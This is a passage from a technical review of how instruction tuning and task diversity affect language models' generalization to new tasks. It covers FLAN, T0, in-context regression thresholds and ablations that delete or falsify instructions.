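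They trained recurrent networks, which process a signal over time, on 50 tasks of the kind psychologists use to study perception and decision-making. The network receives simulated stimuli at various angles and strengths, waits for a signal, and then either responds in some direction or withholds its response. In one task, the correct response is toward the stronger of two stimuli, and in another it is toward the weaker. Related tasks use the same kinds of stimuli, so the stimuli alone often don't determine the correct response.

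For the networks given English instructions, each task had 20 wordings, 15 for training and 5 for testing. A pretrained language model converted each instruction into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the recurrent network received a 64-number version of it. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so training changed only the recurrent network and a linear connection between the two. The two best networks averaged 97% and 94% correct when given the test wordings for tasks they had been trained on.

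Riveland and Pouget then trained networks on 45 tasks and tested them on the five they had held out. They also trained two networks without English instructions. One received an arbitrary code for each task, and the other received a code they built from ten task features, such as whether to respond to the strongest or the weakest stimulus. The table gives average accuracy on the first attempt at a new task.

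| Source of the task information | Correct on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary code for each task | 39% |
| GPT-2, standard version | 57% |
| Counts of the words in the instruction | 64% |
| BERT | about 66% |
| GPT-2, larger version | 68% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 68% |
| SBERT, trained to represent whole sentences | 79% |
| SBERT, larger version | 83% |
| Hand-coded task structure | 88% |

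The 39% score is not evidence that the network understood new codes, because all the tasks share some requirements, such as withholding a response until the signal, that a network can meet without identifying the task. The network had to use the codes to learn its 45 training tasks, but its training contained no information about what a new code stood for.

All the networks had essentially the same training on the tasks, so the large differences between them come mainly from how they received the instruction. Word counts alone, without any pretraining, raised accuracy by 25 points over arbitrary codes. As Riveland and Pouget note, the presence of "stronger" or "weaker" in an instruction is a strong clue to what to do, and the network can learn the effect of such words from other tasks. The best sentence encoder, SBERT, added another 19 points. Its developers had trained it further on people's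 judgements of how pairs of sentences relate logically, so the encoder already contained much of the network's apparent understanding of new instructions.

Not every form of pretraining helped. The standard GPT-2 encoder did worse than word counts, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version beat them only slightly. Riveland and Pouget conclude that exposure to the meaning of whole sentences mattered more than model size. However, they compared fixed embeddings from a few models, and a language model that generates its own answers may use its knowledge differently.

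Letting the last layers of the encoders learn from the tasks too improved the large SBERT network's performance from 83% to 86%, but adding nonlinear layers between the encoder and the recurrent network lowered accuracy on new tasks. The paper suggests that the extra flexibility led the network to fit the training tasks too closely, while a simple connection preserved more of the encoder's knowledge about which sentences have similar meanings.

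Another test checked whether the networks relied on the instructions for the held-out tasks. It paired the stimuli for one held-out task with the instruction for another, and the best networks lost the most accuracy. This is evidence that they used the instructions, since a network that inferred the task from its stimuli would lose little. But the best networks also had the most accuracy to lose, and a drop alone doesn't show that they carried out the substituted instruction.

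Holding out five tasks at random may leave close relatives of each in the training set. In a stricter test, Riveland and Pouget held out four to six tasks from the same family. The two SBERT networks then scored 71% and 72%, and the network with hand-coded structure scored 72%. Even an ideal description of how the tasks relate was less useful when the network had practised fewer of the relevant skills. An encoder can supply the meaning of an instruction, but the network must still have learned the skills to carry it out.

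### Tasks specified by worked examples

Other researchers have looked more closely at how the number of training tasks affects generalization, using prompts that specify the task through worked examples. Working out a task from such examples, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. An example consists of eight random numbers and a target, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by the coefficients, plus noise. After up to 16 examples, the network has to predict the next target. The researchers trained the network on a fixed set of M tasks and tested it on newly drawn ones.

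They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor stores all M training tasks and averages their coefficients, weighting each task in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is its total squared error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower expected training loss, but on a new task it can only blend the tasks it has stored. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the prompt alone as

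(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the example inputs, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is optimal when the list of coefficients can be any draw from the underlying normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues placed the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 and 33,000, because the effect of training on more examples of each task reversed there. From about 1,000 tasks up to the threshold, the extra examples moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression, while above the threshold they moved them closer to it.

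Networks above the threshold could therefore solve new tasks nearly optimally, even though memorizing the training tasks would have given a lower training loss.

The threshold depended on the set-up. For a smaller network, it lay between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but also worsened performance. Doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the threshold, a modest increase given how quickly the range of possible tasks grows with each added coefficient.

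As with the narrow families of rules, the spread of the training tasks matters here. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites regression experiments by Goddard and colleagues in which the training tasks covered only a limited range of directions. Networks trained on a range narrower than about 120° failed outside it, while those trained on a wider range generalized to every direction. When the answers were noisier, the range had to be about 135°.

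### Why memorization gives way to generalization

Raventós and colleagues concluded from the network's distance from ridge regression that, above the threshold, longer training would keep moving it toward the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, measured the network's distance from both ideal predictors. Over 100,000 training steps with 256 or 512 tasks, past the apparent threshold in their experiments, the network moved closer to both and seemed to approach the memorizing one faster, even while its performance on new tasks still looked good.

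With 64 tasks, the network first approached the generalizing predictor and then moved away from it. Wurgaft and colleagues think this would probably happen at every number of tasks they examined if training lasted long enough, but that is an extrapolation. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a related pattern. Training loss always falls, but test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

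To explain the pattern, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better, but it has to store every task. The odds that the network behaves like the memorizing predictor rather than the generalizing one follow the formula

log odds = γN¹⁻ᵅΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is than the generalizing predictor's, and ΔC measures how much more complex the memorizing predictor is. Early in training, N is small and the simpler, generalizing predictor dominates. As N grows, the difference in loss counts for more and can eventually outweigh the difference in complexity. Adding tasks makes memorization more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the switch to memorization comes later. If the two predictors become nearly identical on the training data,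 the switch might never happen.

Wurgaft and colleagues set γ, α and a third constant inside ΔC by fitting the formula to trained networks. With those three values, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs in three kinds of task. Complexity was harder to measure. They estimated it by compressing the code and data for each predictor, and in three classification set-ups they had to multiply one of the estimates by five to get a good fit. They also found that wider networks memorized more, which the formula accounts for with a smaller penalty on complexity. Larger models may therefore need more tasks before they generalize, at least when they start from random weights.

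Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds with different causes. Each task was a Markov chain, a random process that moves among ten states with fixed probabilities. A two-layer transformer read a sequence from one chain and had to predict the next state. It could generalize by counting which states followed which in the prompt. It could also memorize by identifying which training chain had produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities.

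The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, depends on which of these two methods the network learns first. The part of the network that counts pairs of states takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorizing takes longer with more chains. Below 94 chains, the network memorizes first and never learns to count pairs. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds, some learned to generalize fairly quickly and others had not done so by the end of training.

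Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network generalizes first but later switches to memorizing. The upper threshold appears to be a capacity limit, since beyond it the network can't store and retrieve the chains well enough to benefit from memorizing. Gibson and colleagues estimated this threshold rather than observing it directly. They based the estimate on how quickly the time needed to memorize grows as chains are added. Extrapolating the share of chains memorized gave a similar figure of about 5,000.

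The two thresholds help explain the earlier disagreement. A network can pass the threshold where it starts to generalize and still keep memorizing. Whether it eventually loses the ability to handle new tasks depends on its capacity and how long training lasts.

### What carries over to verbal instructions

Sixteen examples of a new regression task contain enough information to estimate its coefficients, and a network trained on a million such tasks could learn a general method for doing so. By contrast, the instruction "list the actors named in this review" is useful only to a reader who knows what the words mean, and a network can't work out what an actor is from the letters of "actors". That knowledge has to come from other training, as it did in the networks with a pretrained sentence encoder. Find-and-replace rules are closer to worked examples because they contain the strings the network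 needs.

An instruction also makes memorization easier because it names the training task, whereas with worked examples a network has to infer the task before it can recall the answer. Gibson and colleagues tested this by giving part of their network the identity of the current chain during training. Memorization became faster, and the number of chains needed for generalization rose about tenfold. If a network treats written instructions as labels, it may likewise need more tasks than the experiments with worked examples suggest. But this is one result from a two-layer network, and the label had no meaning that could help with a new chain, as a written instruction does if the network can interpret it.

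A few experiments combine the two formats. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), small transformers learn regression tasks from up to 20 examples, and half of the prompts also contain a description of the task. How often descriptions are relevant in training determines how much weight the networks learn to give them. If descriptions are more or less reliable at test time than in training, that weight is wrong. A network can therefore give an instruction too little weight because instructions were unreliable in its training data.

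*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* adds a test of repeated instructions, in which a small transformer received several instructions in each prompt, some of them exact copies. The model learned to treat distinct wordings as more evidence about the task than copies of the same wording, and the difference was larger when the wordings in its training data were more independent. An instruction's influence therefore depends on both its meaning and the patterns in which instructions appeared during training.

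The general findings about the number and variety of tasks are more likely to carry over than the thresholds. At a fixed budget, adding tasks often helped more than adding examples of the same tasks, and a large but narrow set of tasks could fail completely. The thresholds ranged from 94 Markov chains to over 16,000 regression tasks, and they changed with network size, task difficulty and training length. There is no reason to expect any of these figures to hold for requests in English.

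The experiments also don't test whether the instruction serves as the model's goal. Each prompt has one correct answer, and the researchers did not build in an alternative to following the instruction that would score as well.

FLAN and T0 each used about sixty datasets, fewer than the task count at any of these thresholds. If models like them do follow new instructions, a likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught them most of what the words mean and many of the skills the tasks require. Fine-tuning on many tasks would then mainly teach them to select and combine those skills based on the instruction, which may take far fewer tasks than learning everything from scratch.

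## Tests on new tasks after training on many language tasks

Researchers test whether instruction tuning helps a model with new tasks by holding out one type of task from training. They rewrite examples from existing datasets as instructions and responses, group the datasets by type of task, fine-tune the model on all but one group, and test it on the group they left out. If the model does better on that group than it did before fine-tuning, something it learned from the other tasks carried over. The model may have learned to understand instructions, but researchers can't tell that from the score alone.

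### FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues wrote ten prompt templates for each of 62 public datasets, which they divided into 12 groups. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of the sentiment of one. One template for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" For classification tasks, they also listed the possible answers in the prompt. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LaMDA-PT, a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters, for each group they tested. They left that group and closely related datasets out of training. When testing natural language inference, for example, they also left out the paraphrase datasets.

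Sanh, Webson and colleagues also used 62 datasets, but they tested a single model on four held-out types of task: natural language inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. They encouraged the 36 contributors who wrote the prompts to be inventive. In one prompt, the administrator of a question-and-answer website asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge. The main T0 model had 11 billion parameters.

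In zero-shot tests, FLAN beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on 20 of 25 datasets, and T0 matched or beat it on 9 of 11. But GPT-3 was pretrained differently, so comparing a model with itself before fine-tuning is a better measure of the effect of instruction tuning. T0 beat its untuned version on all 11 held-out datasets, with identical prompts.

FLAN's gains were uneven. On seven tests of commonsense and pronoun reference, most of them unfinished sentences to complete, it beat its untuned version on only three. Wei and colleagues explain that instructions are largely redundant for such tasks because the model already learned to continue text in pretraining. T0 did poorly on one such test, HellaSwag, with a median accuracy of 34% across prompts. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions, accuracy rose to 58%.

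### How many tasks, and how many examples of each

To measure the effect of adding tasks, Wei and colleagues held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from memory. They then fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on one to seven of the other task groups, adding the largest first.

| Groups used for fine-tuning | Datasets | Average score on held-out groups |
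|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 49.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 26 | 59.3 |
| 4 | 30 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 34 | 60.8 |
| 6 | 37 | 61.9 |
| 7 | 39 | 63.5 |

The paper notes that performance had not levelled off at seven groups, but the gains had slowed. The second and third groups together added 9.4 points, while the last four added 4.2. This might be because the later groups contained fewer datasets. The fourth group, sentiment analysis, added nothing. With only one order tested, we can't tell whether sentiment analysis is a poor training task or whether the model had already learned the relevant skills from translation, summarization and reading comprehension.

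With the same seven groups, using up to four datasets per group instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference, which surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to particular wordings. Sanh and colleagues, however, found that going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. They suggest that their prompts were more varied than FLAN's.

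Adding datasets did less to make T0 robust to wording. The median score rose on all five held-out datasets in the comparison when the number of training datasets grew from 39 to 49, and again when it grew to 55. But the spread of scores across different wordings of the same request shrank on only one of the five after the first increase and on two after the second. We would expect wording to matter less if the model were getting better at understanding what each request meant. However, the researchers point out that the spread could be misleading, because some prompts always did badly, so it widened when the others improved.

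Much larger collections followed in 2022, including Super-NaturalInstructions (more than 1,600 tasks), Meta's OPT-IML and the mixture behind Google's Flan-PaLM. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, cite the Flan-PaLM work as evidence that training on more tasks and more distinct instructions keeps improving results on unseen tasks. They also cite the Super-NaturalInstructions finding that about 60 examples per task are enough, and that using all available examples can make results on new tasks worse.

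Mueller and colleagues confirmed this with T5-Large, a much smaller model than FLAN. They fine-tuned it on 619 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 93 tasks from held-out categories, with three worked examples in each prompt. Models trained on 10 examples per task (6,190 in total) did better on the new tasks than models trained on up to 5,000 per task (about 1.5 million). Like the experiments with find-and-replace rules, this suggests that extra examples of familiar tasks help little. Here, though, the extra examples made performance on new tasks worse, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting general knowledge from pretraining.

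Newer models have replaced all of these. By 2022, OpenAI was training InstructGPT on people's annotations, for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, rather than relying on converted research datasets. Researchers still experiment with the old collections. *ADAPT* (2025), which studies how to divide a fixed training budget among tasks, uses the 20 largest task types in Super-NaturalInstructions. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects training examples from a pool that includes Flan v2, a successor to FLAN's data.

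### Small models

In the FLAN study, Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned five sizes of the same model and tested them on 13 held-out tasks. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved substantially, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, whereas the large ones had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

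T0's results are evidence against a simple size threshold, since a version with 3 billion parameters improved on held-out tasks. Sanh and colleagues suggest this may be because their prompts were more varied, or because T0's pretraining included filling in gaps in a text, which other studies had found to be more effective preparation than only predicting the next word. Neither group tested these explanations, so the FLAN result may depend on its particular model and data.

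Size had the opposite effect in the regression experiments, where wider networks memorized more, but those networks had not learned what words mean through pretraining.

### Training with and without instructions

The gains so far could have come entirely from training on many tasks rather than from the instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA-PT on the same tasks without instructions. One version received only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its French translation. Another received the name of the task and dataset before each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]".

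The table gives average scores for four held-out groups. The first row averages the scores the paper reports for the untuned model on the same datasets, when given prompts in the style of GPT-3's. The paper's own comparison does not include this row.

| Prompts in fine-tuning | Prompts in the test | Language inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
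| No fine-tuning | GPT-3 style | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Input only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Fine-tuning on many tasks with instructions raised the average score by almost 17 points, while fine-tuning without instructions left it about the same. This is good evidence that the gain does not come from multi-task practice alone. The comparison is imperfect, because the model trained without instructions was first given them in the test, and part of its deficit may come from the unfamiliar prompt format. Wei and colleagues could hardly have avoided this, since a test without instructions would not have specified which new task to perform.

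The versions trained with dataset names scored about 8 points lower on new tasks than the model trained on full instructions, even though a name identifies a training task just as well as a sentence does. As in the experiments that compared arbitrary codes with English sentences, the wording seems to help because it connects a new task to things the model already knows. Dataset names provide some of that connection too, since they contain words such as "translation" and "French", so the gap probably understates the difference between an instruction and an arbitrary code.

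Dataset names did best only on language inference, and their lead there came from one small dataset, CB, which has 56 test examples. The dataset-name version scored 83.9 on CB, while FLAN averaged 64.1 across templates. Without CB, both versions average about 54 on language inference. The whole advantage of full instructions therefore came from the other three task groups.

Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect in *An Exploration of Methods for Zero-shot Transfer in Small Language Models*, a workshop study of models with fewer than 500 million parameters. They used 46 dialogue tasks, such as classifying a speaker's intent or writing the next reply. In each of three rounds, they trained on 40 tasks and tested on the other six. They trained each model once with instructions and once without.

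Training on the dialogue tasks without instructions improved results by an average of 37.6% over the same models before that training. Adding instructions improved them by only about 2% more, and the effect varied by model and type of task. The 406-million-parameter model gained 4% on classification but lost 2% on tasks that involved writing text. The 139-million-parameter model lost 1% on classification and gained 3% on writing.

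However, the models trained without instructions still received an answer template, which was text at the end of the input that specified the task and left a gap for the answer. The study therefore compares a short description of the task with a longer one, which is closer to FLAN's comparison of dataset names with instructions than to its comparison with bare inputs. FLAN gained about 8 points from the fuller description, but these models gained very little. Their English may have been too weak for them to benefit from the extra sentence. The tasks, all about dialogue, may also have been so similar that the template contained all the information the models needed.

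The exact wording could still matter a lot in a single task. When the task was to choose the right answer from a list, three of the ten instructions mentioned a mask token, a placeholder that appeared in only 2 of the 46 tasks. Accuracy averaged 39% with those three instructions and 60% with the other seven. An average over many instructions can therefore hide a model's failure to interpret some of them.

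### Learning to answer at all

Before fine-tuning, LaMDA-PT often didn't treat an instruction as a request. When Wei and colleagues gave it "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Its scores on most tasks that involved writing text were close to zero with FLAN's instructions, so the researchers used GPT-3's prompts for the untuned model. Any training that teaches a model to respond to a request instead of continuing it could therefore greatly improve its scores on new tasks, even if the model learns nothing about those tasks or what instructions mean.

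One way to estimate this effect is to test the untuned model with worked examples in the prompt that show it what to do.

| Held-out dataset | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with worked examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English translation | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
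| Language inference (ANLI, first round) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three datasets, a few worked examples brought LaMDA-PT, the untuned model, almost exactly to FLAN's level. LaMDA-PT could already judge reviews, answer trivia questions and translate French, so instruction tuning mainly enabled it to do these things on request. That change is useful and fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to select skills it already has, but it is little evidence that the model learned to do new tasks.

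On ANLI, by contrast, worked examples did not help the untuned model, while FLAN improved by 8 points. Wei and colleagues suggest that language inference rarely occurs naturally in pretraining text and is awkward to phrase as a continuation, which is how GPT-3's prompts phrased it. FLAN's templates phrase it as an ordinary question, so better phrasing could account for some of the improvement.

T0's results are harder to explain this way. For each test question, the researchers counted the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice. The untuned model never had to write anything, so it couldn't lose points by rambling. T0 still beat its untuned version on every held-out dataset, so it must have learned more than how to produce an answer. But it might have learned to assign sensible probabilities to words like "yes" and "no" after a question, which would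 help on many tasks without requiring a detailed reading of the instruction.

### Learning the format of answers

Many of the training and test tasks have answers of the same form. FLAN's classification prompts ended with a list of options in both training and testing. A model that learned to choose from such a list would have an advantage on any new classification task. The list can also reveal the task. If a prompt contains two sentences and the options "yes", "no" and "it is not possible to tell", the task is probably to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

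Instructions alone often weren't enough when the required format was harder to guess. Adding worked examples to FLAN's prompts improved its results on every group of tasks, especially translation, closed-book questions and turning structured data into sentences. On WebNLG, a dataset for that last task, a score for overlap with human-written text rose from 50.6 to 68.5. Wei and colleagues suggest that the examples helped the model understand the output format.

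### Resemblance between training and test tasks

A model may also do better on a new task because it practised the relevant skills on a similar one. Researchers try to prevent this by grouping tasks, but any grouping depends partly on judgement. Sanh and colleagues mostly grouped datasets by format rather than by the skill they require, and call their grouping an imperfect heuristic. They held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to language inference.

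Albalak and colleagues' results suggest how much a new task's resemblance to the training tasks matters. One of their models had trained on a broad collection of tasks like T0's, almost all of them classification tasks. Before any training on dialogue, it did 57% better than the standard model on new classification tasks but only 5% better on tasks that involved writing text. Summarization was the only writing task in the collection, and this model did better on it than any of the models trained on dialogue.

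Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the effect of a single related task more clearly in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained small transformers from scratch on up to 16 tasks involving whole numbers, always for 20,000 steps. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 examples of a new task, finding the number that comes before a given one. Models trained on four tasks got less than 1% right, while those trained on eight got 72%.

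The eight tasks included finding the next number and the four did not, so the improvement may not come from variety. When Meng and colleagues removed that task, accuracy fell from 72% to 17%. Doubling the number of tasks to 16 lowered accuracy to 21%, and doubling the training steps as well raised it only to 36%. The models trained on eight tasks never learned to sort a list from 20 examples. These are averages of three runs that varied widely, and the models learned the new task by further training rather than from an instruction. Even so, a rising score on held-out tasks could come from adding one closely related task, which is a problem for any experiment that adds groups of tasks in a single order.

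The tasks used with pretrained models aren't related in such simple ways, so Mueller and colleagues measured transfer indirectly. They trained the instruction-tuned model further on five examples of each new task, with no worked examples in the prompt, to see how easily it learned the task. The tasks it learned easily were nearly always those it did well on when its weights stayed fixed and the prompt contained worked examples. The correlation between the two rankings of tasks was 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order.

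Some tasks are easier than others, which would produce a high correlation anyway. But when the researchers raised the limit on training examples per task from 50 to 5,000, the changes in the two measures were also correlated, at 0.71. So performance on a new task seems to depend partly on how close the model already is to being able to do it, as well as on how well it uses the prompt.

The same study contains evidence that using the prompt is a separate skill. During the first 50,000 steps of instruction tuning, the model got much better at new tasks specified by worked examples but worse at learning new tasks through further training. The correlation between the two changes was only 0.25. Early in training, the model was probably learning to use the information in the prompt rather than acquiring skills that transferred to the new tasks. Since the prompts contained worked examples, the result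 may not apply fully to instructions in words.

Researchers now sometimes choose training data to resemble the test. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* uses a few examples from each benchmark to select about 1,350 training examples from a pool of 270,000. This is a sensible way to get good results from little training data, but the benchmark is no longer held out in the way FLAN's test groups were. The diversity of instruction data is also difficult to measure. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) observes that researchers lack a clear definition of it, and that few had checked whether their measures predict a model's performance.

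### Several instructions for one input

Most of these benchmarks pair each input with one task, so they don't test instruction use directly. Wei and colleagues give a few examples that do. When they reversed a question about the sentiment of a text, FLAN changed its answer accordingly. But when they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. It also failed to return the second word of a sentence.

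These failures are only anecdotes about a model from 2021, but the Danish one is what we would expect from a model that translates whenever a prompt names a language. FLAN could have learned to do this from the many translation requests in its training data.

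## What happens when the instruction is removed, reworded or falsified

If training on many tasks teaches a model to understand instructions, damaging the instructions should make it perform worse. Researchers have tested this by deleting, scrambling and rewording instructions, and by replacing them with false ones. In several of these experiments, the models' scores barely changed.

The meaning of such a result depends on when researchers damage the instructions. If they train a model on sound instructions and damage them only in the test, unchanged answers show that the model isn't using whatever they damaged. If they instead train one model on damaged instructions and another on sound ones, equal scores on new tasks show that a model can learn what the test measures without sound instructions. But the model trained on sound instructions may still rely on information in them that the other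 model learned to do without.

### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 prompt templates for natural language inference. The templates were of five kinds:

- Instructive templates ask the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence.
- Moderately misleading templates ask about a related task, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first.
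- Extremely misleading templates ask something unrelated, such as whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates put a stray remark between the sentences, such as advice on boiling bonito flakes for stock.
- Null templates contain only the two sentences.

A model's answer was whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability. Without training examples, most of the models, including GPT-3, scored only slightly above chance. The exceptions were the T0 models, whose instruction tuning had included no language inference.

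The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, but no better than with moderately misleading ones. T0++, which is the same size but was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind. We would expect this trend if larger size and more training tasks make models more likely to use instructions.

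Even so, T0++ scored 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model answering that question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. With a template containing a complaint about inflections in Middle English, T0++ scored 72%. It was clearly doing natural language inference on these prompts without being instructed to.

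In a second set of experiments, Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned models on 4 to 256 examples of language inference, using the same template in training and testing, while GPT-3 received 16 worked examples in its prompt. Every model learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. But the models were trained on a single task, so reading the instruction couldn't lower the training loss. A good instruction could only have improved the model's starting point. T0++ performed better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones before this training, but the difference was no longer significant after 16 examples.

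The meaning of the answer words affected performance much more than the instruction did. For ALBERT, a small model with 235 million parameters, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points after 32 examples. Models also learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as answers than from an instructive template with "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models were not simply ignoring their prompts, because null templates gave much worse results than irrelevant ones. Punctuation also had a large effect on results with irrelevant templates but not with instructive ones. A question mark after two sentences may have been enough to prompt a yes-or-no judgement about them, whatever the question said.

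They compared the models with how they expected people to behave, rather than with people's answers to the same prompts. That expectation is more likely to be right for misleading questions than for irrelevant remarks. A person who saw two closely related sentences, a comment about soup stock and a choice between "yes" and "no" might also guess that the task was to compare the sentences. But most people would answer the question if asked whether a sentence was grammatical.

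### Training without the task definition

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, removed information from the instructions used in training. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, in which each task has a written definition and some worked examples, and tested it on 119 others. For classification tasks, they cut the definition down to a list of the possible labels. For example, a definition that asks which of two sentences makes a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks, such as writing a question about a paragraph, they deleted the definition entirely.

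Models trained and tested with these simplified definitions did almost as well on new tasks as models trained and tested with the full ones. Similarly, a T0 model with 3 billion parameters scored 60.7 with simplified prompts and 61.9 with the originals. However, the prompts in the T5 experiment also contained two worked examples, which still showed the model what to do when the definition was deleted.

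Kung and Peng repeated the comparison with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, and with Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that had already received instruction tuning. These prompts contained one worked example. For Alpaca, they also simplified the definitions only in the test, which lets us compare the two ways of altering the instructions. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for classification tasks, and a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference text for writing tasks.

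| Model | When definitions were simplified | Classification, full to simplified | Writing, full to simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on these tasks | Training and test | 59.2 to 56.6 | 48.8 to 45.8 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on these tasks | Training and test | 59.3 to 56.2 | 48.7 to 45.7 |
| Alpaca, without this fine-tuning | Test only | 45.1 to 41.7 | 44.4 to 34.8 |

Alpaca's score on writing tasks fell by almost 10 points when definitions were removed at test time, so it had been using them. After fine-tuning on similar tasks, the score fell by only 3 points without definitions, probably because the model had learned to get more from the worked example. If Kung and Peng had run only the fine-tuning experiment, Alpaca would have seemed to make little use of definitions.

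They also trained models on worked examples that had the right kind of answer but the wrong content. With up to 50 training examples per task, this hardly affected performance on new tasks, as long as the worked examples in the test were correct. When the test examples were wrong, every model did worse, including the one trained on wrong examples. That model still relied on the content of the examples, a behavior it had learned or kept from pretraining even though its fine-tuning data did not reward it.

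The worst-affected tasks were mainly analogies, such as completing "soda : can. water : ?" with "bottle". When the input is this short, a worked example provides much of the information about which relation to use. The models therefore relied on the prompt most when the input contained the least information about the task.

### Guessing in the right format

Kung and Peng compared their T5 model with a program that picked randomly from the permitted labels, to find out where the gains from instruction tuning came from. Before fine-tuning, T5 gave the exact right answer on 12.8% of classification examples, largely because only 27% of its answers were permitted labels. Fine-tuning on a single example of each training task raised the share of permitted labels to 97% and accuracy to 43%, about the same as the 42.6% scored by random guessing.

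Most of that improvement could therefore have come from learning to answer with one of the available labels. Equal averages don't prove that the model was guessing, since it might have done better than chance on some tasks and worse on others. But comparing the model only with its untuned version would have made it look as if instruction tuning had improved understanding by 30 points. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, about 9 points above guessing, so the model learned more than the format from the larger training set.

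The same problem can hide a model's ability. T0 scored 34% on these classification tasks, worse than guessing, because more than a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, it scored 51%. So a comparison between instruction-tuned models can measure their familiarity with a benchmark's answer format as much as their ability to follow instructions.

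### Which parts of a definition matter

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, sorted the text of the definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions into eight types of content, such as descriptions of the input, the action to perform, the possible labels and what each label means. They then removed one or more types from every definition, retrained the model and tested it on 76 held-out tasks with the same types removed. As in most of Kung and Peng's experiments, the prompts still included two worked examples.

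The table gives overlap scores for two sizes of T5. "Task labels only" means the researchers replaced the definition with a short form listing the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and permitted answers.

| Definition in training and test | 770M model, all tasks | 3B model, all tasks | 3B model, classification | 3B model, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 47.6 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
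| None | 43.6 | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Full, with words in random order | 45.3 | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Without label names and meanings | 43.6 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without secondary details | 48.0 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
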